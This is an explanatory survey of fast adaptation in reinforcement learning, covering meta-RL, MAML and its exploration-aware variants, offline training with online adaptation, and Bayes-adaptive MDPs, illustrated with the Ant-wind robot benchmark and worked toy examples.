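# Fast adaptation of reinforcement-learning policies to unseen environments, from meta-learning to offline training with online adaptation

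## The problem of adapting within a few steps

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing actions, which tends to work well in the environments where the agent practised and badly elsewhere. A walking robot that has only practised in still air may fall in a crosswind. Retraining it from scratch would fix this but can take many interactions with the environment. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, note that a standard algorithm may need hundreds of thousands of interactions even for the toy problem of walking to an unknown point on a circle.

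Fast adaptation aims to adjust a policy to a new environment within a few steps or episodes. Most research on it is called meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL, in which the agent trains in many related environments so that it becomes good at adjusting to a new one. The agent's adaptation budget is the number of steps or episodes it is allowed in the new environment before its performance counts.

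### A robot in the wind

*Fast Adaptation to New Environments via Policy-Dynamics Value Functions* (Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) introduces a benchmark called Ant-wind. A simulated four-legged robot must walk forward as fast as it can while wind blows from a direction it cannot sense.

At each time step the robot is in a state $s$, roughly the positions and speeds of its body and joints. It takes an action $a$, a set of torques for the joints. The dynamics $P(s'|s,a)$ give the probability of each possible next state $s'$, and the reward $r = R(s,a)$ scores the step, here mostly by forward speed. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from a starting state to the end is an episode, and its return is the sum of its rewards,

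$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

States, actions, dynamics, reward, discount factor and a distribution of starting states together make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. One MDP is one environment. (Papers often write "task" for this, and they do not all mean the same thing by it. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Advantage Weighting*, even count the policy that recorded the data as part of the task.)

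Two value functions do much of the work in reinforcement learning. $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect when it first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. They let an agent compare actions without playing each one out: if $Q$ is higher for leaning left than for leaning right, the robot should lean left. $Q$ also satisfies a recursion,

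$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q^\pi(s',a')\right],$$

with $s'$ from the dynamics and $a'$ from the policy. Because of this recursion an algorithm can learn $Q$ from single transitions $(s, a, r, s')$ and does not need whole episodes.

All of this holds for a single wind. Leaning left may have a high value when the wind comes from the left but make the robot fall when the wind comes from the right, so each wind has its own $Q$.

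### Families with a hidden parameter

The winds form an environment family: a set of MDPs that share states and actions but differ in dynamics or reward. Raileanu and colleagues write the dynamics as depending on a hidden parameter $d$, here the angle of the wind, which stays fixed for a whole episode. A transition can reveal $d$, because the same torques applied from the same posture move the body differently in different winds. A single state is not enough, since a robot can be tilted to the left in any wind. The transitions that an agent uses to adapt are its context. *Contextual Intelligence* (Biedenkapp, 2026) instead uses "context" for the hidden parameter itself, which is also common in the field. In other families the dynamics stay the same and the reward changes, for instance when the robot has to find out which walking direction is rewarded.

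To test whether an agent can adapt, researchers keep some members of a family of environments out of training. Ant-wind has twenty wind directions, 18 degrees apart. The robot trains in fifteen of them and is tested in the other five, which are adjacent and cover a quarter of the circle. The middle test wind is therefore 54 degrees from the nearest training wind. Many other papers split the environments at random. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) samples 40 environments for each benchmark in its standard experiments, using 30 for training and 10 for testing. With a single hidden parameter, a random split is an easier test because it leaves most test environments close to a training one.

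### Two loops

Beck and colleagues describe meta-RL as learning a learning algorithm. The algorithm is a function $f_\theta$ that takes the data $\mathcal{D}$ gathered so far in one environment and returns the parameters of a policy, $\phi = f_\theta(\mathcal{D})$. Running $f_\theta$ in one environment is the inner loop. The outer loop improves $\theta$ across environments, and for the robot it goes like this:

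1. Pick one of the fifteen training winds.
2. Let the robot walk in it for several episodes, called a trial, while the inner loop revises the policy as data come in.
3. Add up the returns that count.
4. Change $\theta$ so that the inner loop would have scored better, and go back to the first step with another wind.

In a test wind, only the inner loop runs. It can be, for example, a gradient step from a learned starting point, as in MAML, or a network that turns the history into a belief about which environment the agent is in.

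Beck and colleagues note that meta-training takes considerably more data than ordinary training, and that an inner loop fitted to its training environments may do worse in environments unlike them. Meta-training is still worthwhile when an agent will have to adapt often.

### Which episodes count

Let a trial last $H$ episodes with returns $G_0, G_1, \dots, G_{H-1}$, and let the first $K$ be free, so that nothing the agent earns or loses in them affects its score. The meta-RL objective is the expected return over the rest,

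$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim p(\mathcal{M})}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{h=K}^{H-1} G_h \,\middle|\, f_\theta, \mathcal{M}\right]\right],$$

where $p(\mathcal{M})$ is the distribution of environments.

The choice of $K$ and $H$ changes what the agent learns to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot has a cautious gait that earns 600 per episode in any wind but teaches it nothing about the wind. It could instead spend one episode letting the wind push it about to learn how the wind behaves, earning 200, and then earn 900 per episode with a gait fitted to that wind.

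| Trial | Cautious throughout | Probe once, then the fitted gait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| K = 0, H = 2 | 1,200 | 1,100 |
| K = 1, H = 2 | 600 | 900 |
| K = 0, H = 3 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

If the robot has only two episodes and both are scored, it does better by not probing for the wind. If the first episode is free, meaning unscored, probing is much better. Probing is also better without a free episode if the trial is long enough to make up for the reward lost early on. Beck and colleagues state this as a general rule that exploration is more valuable when more scored episodes remain. They add that free episodes encourage risk-taking, which is harmless in a simulator but can damage a real robot if it falls over.

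*Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar, 2020) gives an example of the behaviour a good inner loop produces. The agent must reach a hidden goal on a semicircle, and it receives reward only near the goal. In the first episode it searches along the semicircle until it finds the goal, and in the second it goes straight there.

Papers set $K$ and $H$ differently, so their scores are not directly comparable. Pong, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Online Self-Supervision*, score only the last episode of a trial. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes evaluation by the total reward over the first $k$ episodes, where lowercase $k$ is the number of scored episodes and there are no unscored ones before them. Raileanu and colleagues use a stricter test, in which the robot has a single episode,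 with at most four steps to infer the wind, and the rewards from those steps also count toward the score. In the notation above, this is $K = 0$ and $H = 1$, with all the adaptation inside one episode.

### Problems that look similar

Zero-shot generalisation has no adaptation budget. The usual approach is domain randomisation, training one policy in all the training winds and hoping that it holds up in a new one. Such a policy has to do well on average, and Biedenkapp points out that it is then often second-best in each particular environment. In his example, the environment has a hidden bit, the action is 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 when the action differs from the bit. If both values of the bit are equally likely, a policy that can neither see the bit nor remember past rewards averages one half per step, whatever it does. An agent that remembers its first reward can choose correctly from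 then on. Ant-wind is less extreme, since some gaits are passable in many winds, but Raileanu and colleagues found that a single policy trained in all the training environments coped poorly with new dynamics. The line between zero-shot generalisation and adaptation is not sharp, because a policy with a memory can enter a new wind without any preparation there and still adapt during its first seconds of walking.

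Fine-tuning means training the robot in one wind, or in still air, and then continuing ordinary training in the new wind. Beck and colleagues stress that, unlike in meta-RL, nothing in the first stage prepares for the second. Some meta-RL methods also change the network's weights, so weight changes alone don't distinguish the two approaches. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways of adapting after training by how much new data they use and what happens to the weights. Reading the history or planning ahead leaves the weights unchanged. Test-time training changes them temporarily using limited data, while fine-tuning changes them permanently and needs a longer period of interaction.

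If the robot has a weather vane, the problem becomes multi-task reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a true description of its environment, so it has nothing to infer and no reason to explore. This is generally the easier problem, but Beck and colleagues describe an exception. If the description is only an index, such as "wind number 7", a multi-task policy can't interpret an index it never saw in training. A meta-RL agent may still adapt, because it relies on what it observes of the wind.

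In continual learning, the hidden parameter can change during the robot's working life. The wind may turn or the battery may weaken, and the robot has to keep learning without losing the gaits it already has. In few-shot adaptation, the wind stays the same throughout each trial, and the robot discards what it learned in the inner loop when the trial ends. Biedenkapp argues that real settings mix slow drifts with sudden jumps, such as when a robot steps from pavement onto grass, and that the common assumption of a fixed parameter fits them poorly.

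### Where the data come from

Learning algorithms also differ in whose data they can use, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three cases. An on-policy algorithm updates a policy with data that policy has just collected, so the robot has to walk again after each update. An off-policy algorithm learns from a buffer that includes data from earlier versions of the policy, so the robot walks a good deal less, but it still adds new data to the buffer. In offline learning, the learner uses a fixed dataset recorded by a behaviour policy, which may be unknown, and cannot add to it until training is over.

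Off-policy and offline learning are easily confused because both learn from actions chosen by another policy. The term "batch learning" adds to the confusion. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that some authors use it as a synonym for offline learning and others for methods that collect new data between batches. If an off-policy learner overestimates the value of an unfamiliar torque, it will eventually try that torque, and the robot's fall will correct the estimate. An offline learner never gets that correction, and the resulting false value estimates are known as extrapolation error.

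Meta-RL uses data during meta-training and in the new environment. At each stage the data can be recorded or collected live, and three of the combinations matter here.

| Setting | Data for meta-training | Context in the new wind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online meta-training | The robot walks in the training winds as often as it needs to | The robot gathers it |
| Offline meta-training with recorded test context | Logs from the training winds, nothing more | Somebody supplies a log from the new wind |
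| Offline training with online adaptation | Logs from the training winds, nothing more | The robot gathers it |

Papers conflate different adaptation problems, often under the single name "offline meta-RL". Mitchell and colleagues use the name for a problem in which the agent receives a small batch of data from the test environment, fewer than five trajectories. In a variant, the agent may also collect its own data after receiving the batch. Dorfman and colleagues use the same name for a problem in which the agent must gather information about the test environment itself. *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference and Adaptive Correction* (2026) still draws the context for its test environments from a recorded test dataset.

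Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning with In-Distribution Online Adaptation* that even the earlier methods that gather their own context have extra requirements. They say that the method of Dorfman and colleagues assumes known reward functions, and that the method of Pong and colleagues needs further interaction, without rewards, during meta-training.

Sang, Tang and colleagues, in *PAnDR*, named the third setting "offline-training-online-adaptation" and credited Raileanu and colleagues with having studied it before them. That credit is not quite accurate, because Raileanu and colleagues' training was not entirely offline. Over several rounds, they ran newly selected policies in the training environments and added the results to the training data.

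A method's score in the second setting is not a safe guide to its score in the third. Qian and colleagues tested the same trained agents in both settings and call the second, which uses recorded context, "idealized but impractical". On Ant-Dir, where a four-legged robot must work out which direction to walk in, an earlier method called FOCAL averaged a return of 194 with recorded context and 115 with context it had gathered itself. The gap depends on the benchmark, and on Hopper-Param, a one-legged robot with varying physical parameters, FOCAL's average return fell only from 253 to 245. These are averages over three training runs with a wide spread.

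In the third setting, offline methods usually guard against extrapolation error by keeping the policy close to the recorded actions, but an agent that has to identify the wind may need to try actions the logs do not contain. Ni and colleagues argue in a position paper that offline training should therefore leave uncertain actions some probability, because an action that training has nearly ruled out is hard to recover later.

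People want the third setting because those with real systems tend to have plenty of old records but none from the case in front of them. A robotics company may own years of logs, but letting a half-trained machine practise in every kind of terrain is slow and breaks hardware. In medicine, trying out treatments on patients to train a policy is dangerous, and a new patient, or a new wearer of a prosthetic limb, has no recorded responses to learn from. Sang and colleagues give the example of online advertising, where a firm has masses of data on past users and wants to adjust its strategy to a new user before it has spent much of the advertiser's budget.

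## A starting point that gradient steps can improve

The most familiar inner loop is ordinary reinforcement learning limited to one or two gradient steps. This is nearly useless from random initial weights, because one step does little for a robot that can't yet stand. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced MAML, which keeps the ordinary gradient step but searches for one set of initial weights from which a single step leads to a good policy in any environment of the family. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, call MAML the first landmark among gradient-based meta-learners.

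### The two updates

With $\theta$ for the initial parameters, one round of meta-training on the windy robot goes like this:

1. Pick a batch of training winds. In wind $i$ the robot walks for several episodes with the initial policy $\pi_\theta$. Call these episodes $\mathcal{D}_i$.
2. Estimate from $\mathcal{D}_i$ which change of parameters would raise the return, and take one step that way. The new parameters are $\phi_i$.
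3. Let the robot walk again in the same wind with the adapted policy $\pi_{\phi_i}$, which gives a second batch $\mathcal{D}'_i$.
4. Work out how the return in the second batch would change with a different $\theta$, add this up over the winds, and move $\theta$ accordingly.

The inner and outer updates are

$$\phi_i = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta \hat{J}_i(\theta; \mathcal{D}_i), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i \hat{J}_i(\phi_i; \mathcal{D}'_i),$$

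where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes and $\hat{J}_i$ is an estimate of the expected return in wind $i$ from the episodes after the semicolon. The outer gradient is called the meta-gradient. It measures the return of the adapted policy but differentiates with respect to the parameters from before the adaptation. In a test wind only the first two steps run, several times over if the budget allows. The first batch corresponds to the free episodes of the meta-RL objective, and *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives $K = 1$, $H = 2$ as the simplest case.

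Both updates rely on the policy gradient,

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\,G(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\,\right],$$

where $\tau$ is an episode, $G(\tau)$ its return, and $\log \pi_\theta(\tau)$ the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions. A step along this gradient makes the actions of high-return episodes more likely. The agent can estimate it from episodes alone, without knowing the dynamics.

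The second derivative comes from the chain rule. A change in $\theta$ shifts $\phi_i$ directly, and it also changes the gradient in the inner update, because the algorithm evaluates that gradient at $\theta$. Leaving sampling aside for the moment,

$$\nabla_\theta J_i(\phi_i) = \left(I + \alpha \nabla^2_\theta J_i(\theta)\right)\nabla_{\phi} J_i(\phi_i),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\nabla^2_\theta J_i$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. No program has to write this matrix out, since standard libraries compute its product with a vector in one additional backward pass.

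Finn and colleagues also tested a first-order version of MAML, which omits the second derivatives in the Hessian. On MiniImagenet, an image-classification benchmark, accuracy with one example per class was 48.07% without second derivatives and 48.70% with them. Omitting them made the network computation about a third faster. They suggest that networks of this type are so close to linear that the second derivatives are nearly zero. In reinforcement learning, however, the policy influences which data it trains on, unlike an image classifier, and the second derivatives have a further role, discussed below.

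### Two environments and one parameter

A toy problem shows what the outer loop optimizes. Suppose that a policy has a single parameter $x$, and that in each environment the agent tries to minimize a loss $\frac{a}{2}(x-c)^2$. Environment A has $a = 1$ and $c = 0$. Environment B has $a = 4$ and $c = 1$, so its loss is lowest at a different $x$, and an error of the same size gives four times the loss. The inner step size is 0.2.

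Joint training picks the $x$ with the smallest summed loss. Setting the derivative $x + 4(x-1)$ to zero gives $x = 0.8$, close to B's optimum because errors in B add more to the loss.

MAML looks at the loss after the step. One gradient step turns $x$ into $x' = x - 0.2a(x-c)$, so the distance to the optimum shrinks by a fixed factor:

$$x' - c = (1 - 0.2a)(x - c).$$

A gradient step leaves 80% of the distance to the optimum in A and 20% in B. The loss after the step is therefore $\frac{a}{2}(1-0.2a)^2(x-c)^2$, and MAML weights each environment by $a(1-0.2a)^2$, which is 0.64 for A and 0.16 for B. Setting $0.64x + 0.16(x-1)$ to zero gives $x = 0.2$. This starting point is closer to A's optimum because a gradient step makes less progress there than in B.

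One of the two factors $(1-0.2a)$ is the derivative of $x'$ with respect to $x$, and the $a$ in it is the second derivative of the loss. The first-order version drops this factor, so its weights are $a(1-0.2a)$, which equals 0.8 for both environments, and its starting point is 0.5.

| Start | Summed loss before the step | Loss in A after it | Loss in B after it | Summed loss after it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
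| Joint training, 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.205 | 0.003 | 0.208 |
| First-order MAML, 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| MAML, 0.2 | 1.300 | 0.013 | 0.051 | 0.064 |

Before adaptation, MAML's starting point performs by far the worst of the three. It is useful only if the agent then takes the gradient step, and it is the best starting point only for this step size and number of steps.

### The 2017 experiments

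Finn and colleagues tested MAML in simulation on a moving point, a two-dimensional "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". The policy was a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The tasks in each test differed in reward but shared the same dynamics, so none of these tests resembles Ant-wind.

In the navigation test, the point had to reach a hidden goal in a unit square, and its reward was the negative squared distance to the goal. Each episode lasted at most 100 time steps. Meta-training used 20 episodes for its single inner gradient step, and the test allowed up to four gradient steps with 40 episodes each.

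The cheetah and the ant had to run either at a goal speed or in a goal direction. The goal speed was drawn from 0 to 2 for the cheetah and from 0 to 3 for the ant, and the goal direction was forward or backward. Episodes lasted 200 time steps. Each gradient step used 20 episodes, except in the ant's direction test, which used 40. MAML reached good speeds and directions within two or three gradient steps, outperforming both a randomly initialized policy and one pretrained on all the environments.

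The paper gives exact average returns for two of the tests, and also for a variant that keeps the network's weights fixed and applies the gradient steps only to an extra input vector.

| Gradient steps taken | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation, MAML | −40.41 | −11.68 | −3.33 | −3.23 |
| Navigation, input vector only | −42.42 | −13.90 | −5.17 | −3.18 |
| Cheetah direction, MAML | −50.69 | 293.19 | 313.48 | 315.65 |
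| Cheetah direction, input vector only | −40.49 | −44.08 | −38.27 | −42.50 |

Almost all of the cheetah's gain comes from the first gradient step, which meta-training had optimised. Adapting a small input vector was enough for the point agent but did not improve the cheetah's performance.

The cheetah result provides little evidence about unseen environments, because the family has only two members, forward and backward, and the agent met both in training. At test time it only had to find out which of the two it was in. In *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018) call the cheetah a weak benchmark because an agent can learn it in a few gradient steps from a random start, and they ask people to stop using it.

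A single gradient step also requires a lot of experience. The cheetah needs 20 episodes of 200 time steps, or 4,000 in total, and the ant's direction test needs 8,000. Raileanu and colleagues, who ran MAML as a comparison for their own method, allowed at most four time steps in Ant-wind. Meta-training uses far more experience. In the locomotion tests it ran for up to 500 rounds with 40 environments per round, which comes to as many as 160 million time steps for the cheetah if the second batch was as large as the first.

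### Crediting the first batch

The meta-gradient is noisy because it multiplies several estimates. The inner gradient, the Hessian and the outer gradient each come from only a few episodes, and returns vary a lot between episodes.

There is also a gap in the account so far. The initial parameters affect the later return by a second route, since they determine which episodes the agent collects in the first place. A robot that stands still in its first batch learns nothing about the wind, and the gradient step from that batch will be poor. If the inner step uses a sampled batch $\mathcal{D}$, the full meta-gradient has two terms,

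$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,G(\tau')\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\phi}(\tau') \;+\; G(\tau')\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\mathcal{D})\,\right],$$

where $\tau'$ is an episode after the update. The first term improves the starting point for a given batch. The second makes the batch itself more likely if a high return followed, and so gives credit for useful exploration.

The version of MAML that Finn and colleagues ran had only the first term. Rothfuss, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *ProMP*, attribute the omission to the code and consider the theory sound, while Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, say the derivation already lacked the second term. Either way, the initial policy adapts quickly once it has relevant experience but is not trained to gather it, as *MAME* (2019) describes the problem.

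Stadie and colleagues added the second term and named the result E-MAML. They tested it on Krazy World, a grid world in which the agent has to find out what each kind of tile does, such as give reward or kill the agent. They trained on 32 grids and tested on 64 others, with one gradient step in each. E-MAML learned faster than MAML and visited more kinds of tile, though MAML eventually reached a comparable score. In a set of mazes, MAML typically learned only to avoid the walls, while E-MAML sometimes found the goal. Stadie and colleagues had expected the extra term to make the agent explore, but they call it an open question whether it does.

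E-MAML gives every action in the first batch the same credit, namely the return that came later. If one episode out of twenty revealed the wind, the other nineteen get as much credit as it does. Rothfuss and colleagues therefore return to the version of the objective in which the inner step follows the expected gradient. Differentiating that version gives each first-batch episode $\tau$ a credit proportional to

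$$\left(G(\tau)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\right)^{\top}\left(G(\tau')\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(\tau')\right).$$

The first bracket is the direction in which the early episode pushes the parameters, and the second is the direction that would raise the return after the update. An episode receives credit when the two directions agree.

This credit is part of the Hessian of the expected return, which is hard to estimate. Automatic differentiation of the usual objective omits this credit. An earlier estimator, DiCE, recovers the whole Hessian without bias, but it multiplies probability ratios along the entire episode, which compounds the noise. Rothfuss and colleagues' low variance curvature estimator leaves out the terms that are hardest to estimate and accepts some bias. In three test families, the relative standard deviation of meta-gradients was on average 60% higher with DiCE than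 with this estimator. Their full algorithm, ProMP, also limits how far each outer update can move the policy, so it can make several outer updates from the same episodes. ProMP outperformed MAML and E-MAML in six locomotion families, over at least three runs each.

In their clearest test of exploration, a point agent moves in a square with a goal in one of the four corners and gets reward only near that goal. The agent takes three inner steps. MAML did not learn to search, and it failed. E-MAML learned to wander along long random paths, and its adapted policy narrowly missed the goal. With the low-variance estimator, the initial policy visited all four corners and the adapted policy reached the right one.

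Vuorio and colleagues later argued that this line of work had been estimating the wrong Hessian. An agent computes its gradient step from sampled episodes, so it never takes the expected step. Given those episodes, the step is a fixed function of $\theta$, and automatic differentiation gives its derivative correctly. The effect of $\theta$ on which episodes occur belongs in the second term of the meta-gradient, which E-MAML added. Estimating the expected Hessian, as DiCE and its successors do, therefore adds bias.

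The second term of the meta-gradient contains the log-probability of the whole first batch, which is a sum over episodes, so the term's variance grows with the amount of inner-loop data. Vuorio and colleagues suggest multiplying the term by a coefficient between 0 and 1, which reduces the variance but introduces bias.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, keep the expected step as the target and ask how far a sampled step falls from it. An average of steps is not enough, because the return is a nonlinear function of the parameters, and the gradient at an average point differs from the average of the gradients. Their bound on the resulting bias is

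$$O\!\left(K\alpha^{K}\hat{\sigma}\,|\tau|^{-1/2}\right),$$

where $K$ is here the number of inner steps, $\hat{\sigma}$ the spread of the inner gradient estimates and $|\tau|$ the sample size. Four times as many episodes halve the bound. A further bias, from errors in the Hessian, appears only with two or more inner steps.

The two analyses disagree mostly about what the outer loop should optimise. Vuorio and colleagues have the better target for a deployed agent, because it will take a sampled gradient step from however many episodes it has. The difference between the targets shrinks as the first batch grows, because the sampled step approaches the expected one. This may be why ProMP does well with a Hessian that Vuorio and colleagues consider wrong.

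*Guided Meta-Policy Search* (2019) avoids some of the noise by replacing the outer loop's policy gradient with supervised learning. It first learns a separate policy for each training environment. The outer loop then trains the initial parameters so that one or a few policy-gradient steps reproduce those policies.

### What gradient steps guarantee

People often prefer MAML to methods with a learned inner loop because it is "consistent". A learning algorithm is consistent if it finds the right answer when it has infinite data, a definition that *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) takes from Finn's doctoral thesis. The argument that MAML is consistent has three premises.

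1. In a new environment, the inner loop is an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm. Meta-training has only chosen its initial parameters.
2. From any initial parameters, a policy-gradient algorithm with enough data keeps improving the policy until it is optimal.
3. The agent has enough data.

If all three hold, MAML reaches an optimal policy in any environment, even one far outside the training range. A network that keeps its weights fixed and adapts by taking its history as input has no such guarantee, because nothing ensures that it responds sensibly to a history unlike those in its training data.

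The inner loop is a real learning algorithm by construction, but whether it can improve any policy is much less certain. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that deep reinforcement learning usually has no such guarantee. In the toy problem, each step multiplies the distance to the optimum by $1 - 0.2a$. For an unseen environment with $a = 12$, this factor is −1.4, so every step overshoots and the loss nearly doubles each time. A smaller step size would prevent the overshooting, but no step size helps an agent that never finds any reward, because all its returns are zero and so is the gradient.

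Xiong and colleagues ran the experiment with large budgets. They meta-trained agents in one range of environments and adapted them in another, then scored the result on a scale where 0 is an untrained network and 1 is a network trained from scratch on the same budget. For comparison, they tested VariBAD, which infers the environment from history, first with fixed weights and then with gradient updates to all of them.

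| Change from training to test | Budget for gradient updates, in time steps | MAML | VariBAD, weights fixed | VariBAD, weights updated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation, goals on another quarter of the circle | 2 million | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.91 |
| The same, with reward only near the goal | 5 million | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Cheetah, another range of speeds | 2 million | 0.99 | −0.05 | 0.99 |
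| Cheetah, from set speeds to running as far as possible | 5 million | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| From cheetah to ant or the reverse | 10 million | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.66 |

These averages over three runs support the argument when the reward is informative. They also show that consistency is not unique to MAML, since VariBAD does about as well in most rows when it also takes gradient steps. In the sparse-reward row, meta-training hurt MAML's agent by teaching it to search only where the training goals had been. The agent never received a reward, and its gradients stayed at exactly zero for the whole budget.

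A score near 1 means only that MAML did as well as training from scratch, which a random start achieves by definition. The score doesn't measure whether the learned start saves time. For the cheetah's speeds, it generally did when the new range was closer to the training range than to standing still. The budgets are also very large for fast adaptation. Two million time steps are 10,000 cheetah episodes, 500 times as many as Finn and colleagues used for one gradient step.

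Consistency does not guarantee good performance on a small budget, because none of its premises concern speed. In the toy problem, both starts eventually succeed, and the summed loss from either is below 0.004 after ten steps. But in an unseen environment with $a = 0.1$, each step covers only 2% of the remaining distance, so covering 90% of the initial distance takes 114 steps. The guarantee still holds, but an agent limited to three steps gains almost nothing. A single step can even do harm. *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the term "negative adaptation" for environments in which the update lowers the return.

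So MAML's results after one or two gradient steps, like those of competing methods, depend on the new environment resembling the training environments. The guarantee matters as a fallback when fast adaptation has failed and the agent will stay in its new environment for a long time.

### The price of fresh episodes

The policy gradient is on-policy, meaning it averages over episodes from the current policy, so each inner step needs new episodes. As *Reusable Options through Gradient-based Meta Learning* (2022) notes, the number of samples therefore grows linearly with the number of inner steps. In principle, one could reweight the old episodes by how much more or less likely they are under the new policy, but the weights are products over every time step and soon become erratic.

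Each step also needs many episodes. In the toy problem, the true gradient in environment A is 0.2 at MAML's start. If a single episode estimates the gradient with a random error of standard deviation 1, a step based on one episode goes the wrong way 42% of the time. The error adds 0.1 to the expected summed loss, more than doubling it. Averaging over 25 episodes reduces this increase to 0.004.

This makes adaptation to a test wind slow, since the robot must also finish its episodes before the first update. It also rules out meta-training on offline data. The first batch has to come from the current initial policy and the second from the adapted policy, and both policies change in every round, so no log recorded in advance contains the episodes the algorithm requires. MACAW, the method of Mitchell and colleagues, keeps the learned starting point but replaces the policy gradient with an inner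 loop that can learn from recorded data.

*Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Ada and Ugur, 2024) reduces the number of real episodes needed at test time by letting the agent practise in a learned model. The method builds on NORML, a version of MAML for families of environments whose dynamics vary and whose rewards are missing at test time. NORML learns a function that scores a transition $(s, a, s')$ and uses the score in place of the reward in the inner step. It needs 25 real episodes in the new environment.

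Ada and Ugur's method needs one episode from the new environment. They store the transitions from meta-training and use them to train a second network, which turns a few transitions into vectors, averages them, and predicts the next state for any state and action. At test time the agent records a single episode and feeds it to this network. It then generates synthetic episodes by choosing actions with the initial policy and using the network to predict the next states. These episodes come from the current policy, as the policy gradient requires, and need no further interaction with the environment. NORML's learned function scores them, and the inner step proceeds as usual. Ada and Ugur tested the method on a point agent, a cartpole whose angle sensor has an unknown bias, and a two-legged walker with varying physical parameters, and report that it adapted with far fewer real samples than the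 baselines.

The initial policy still needs online meta-training, so only the added network learns from stored data. Training on synthetic episodes also weakens the consistency argument, which relied on the inner loop learning from the real environment. If the network mispredicts the new dynamics, further gradient steps on synthetic episodes fit the policy to the wrong dynamics, and only more real episodes can correct the error.

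## Inferring the environment from history

The simulated cheetah in MAML's experiments runs for 4,000 time steps before the policy's first update. The outcome of each step depends on the environment, so a few steps may be enough to identify it. A policy that takes the history as an input can use this evidence immediately, without changing its weights.

Beck and colleagues describe the unknown environment as a hidden state. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent sees only part of the state. The robot's full state is its posture plus the wind direction, but it sees only its posture. Meta-RL is a special case in which the hidden part stays fixed for the whole trial. In a POMDP, the best action depends on the entire history, or on a summary that keeps everything relevant. The belief, a probability distribution over environments, is such a summary.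 Beck and colleagues divide the methods into black-box methods, which use a general network to map history to actions, and task-inference methods, which train part of the network to estimate the environment.

### The belief as part of the state

Let $h_t$ be the states, actions and rewards up to time $t$. The belief $b_t(\mathcal{M}) = p(\mathcal{M} \mid h_t)$ starts at the distribution of environments $p(\mathcal{M})$, and Bayes' rule updates it after each transition:

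$$b_{t+1}(\mathcal{M}) \propto b_t(\mathcal{M})\; p_{\mathcal{M}}(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Environments that made the transition likely gain probability at the expense of the others.

A Bayes-adaptive MDP, or BAMDP, adds this belief to the state. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, trace the construction back to work from the 1960s. The new state is the pair $(s, b)$, and its reward and dynamics are averages under the belief:

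$$R^+(s,b,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim b}\left[R_{\mathcal{M}}(s,a)\right], \qquad P^+(s' \mid s,b,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim b}\left[P_{\mathcal{M}}(s' \mid s,a)\right].$$

Once the agent has seen the next state and the reward, Bayes' rule fixes the next belief $b'$. The optimal value function then satisfies the usual recursion,

$$Q(s,b,a) = R^+(s,b,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',b',a')\right].$$

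An action can now be valuable because it may earn reward or because it may lead to a belief from which the agent can earn more later. The policy that maximises return in the BAMDP is called Bayes-optimal. It explores only as much as is expected to increase return in the remaining time, and it needs no separate curiosity bonus.

Solving a BAMDP exactly is feasible only for tiny problems. The designer rarely knows the form of the true dynamics, the Bayesian update is often intractable, and planning over a continuous space of beliefs is hard. However, training doesn't require computing the averages $R^+$ and $P^+$. Dorfman and colleagues prove that if each trial draws an environment from the prior and runs the policy in it, the next states and rewards, given the history, follow the averaged distributions. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains a history-dependent policy on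 sampled environments therefore optimises that policy for the BAMDP, whether or not it represents a belief.

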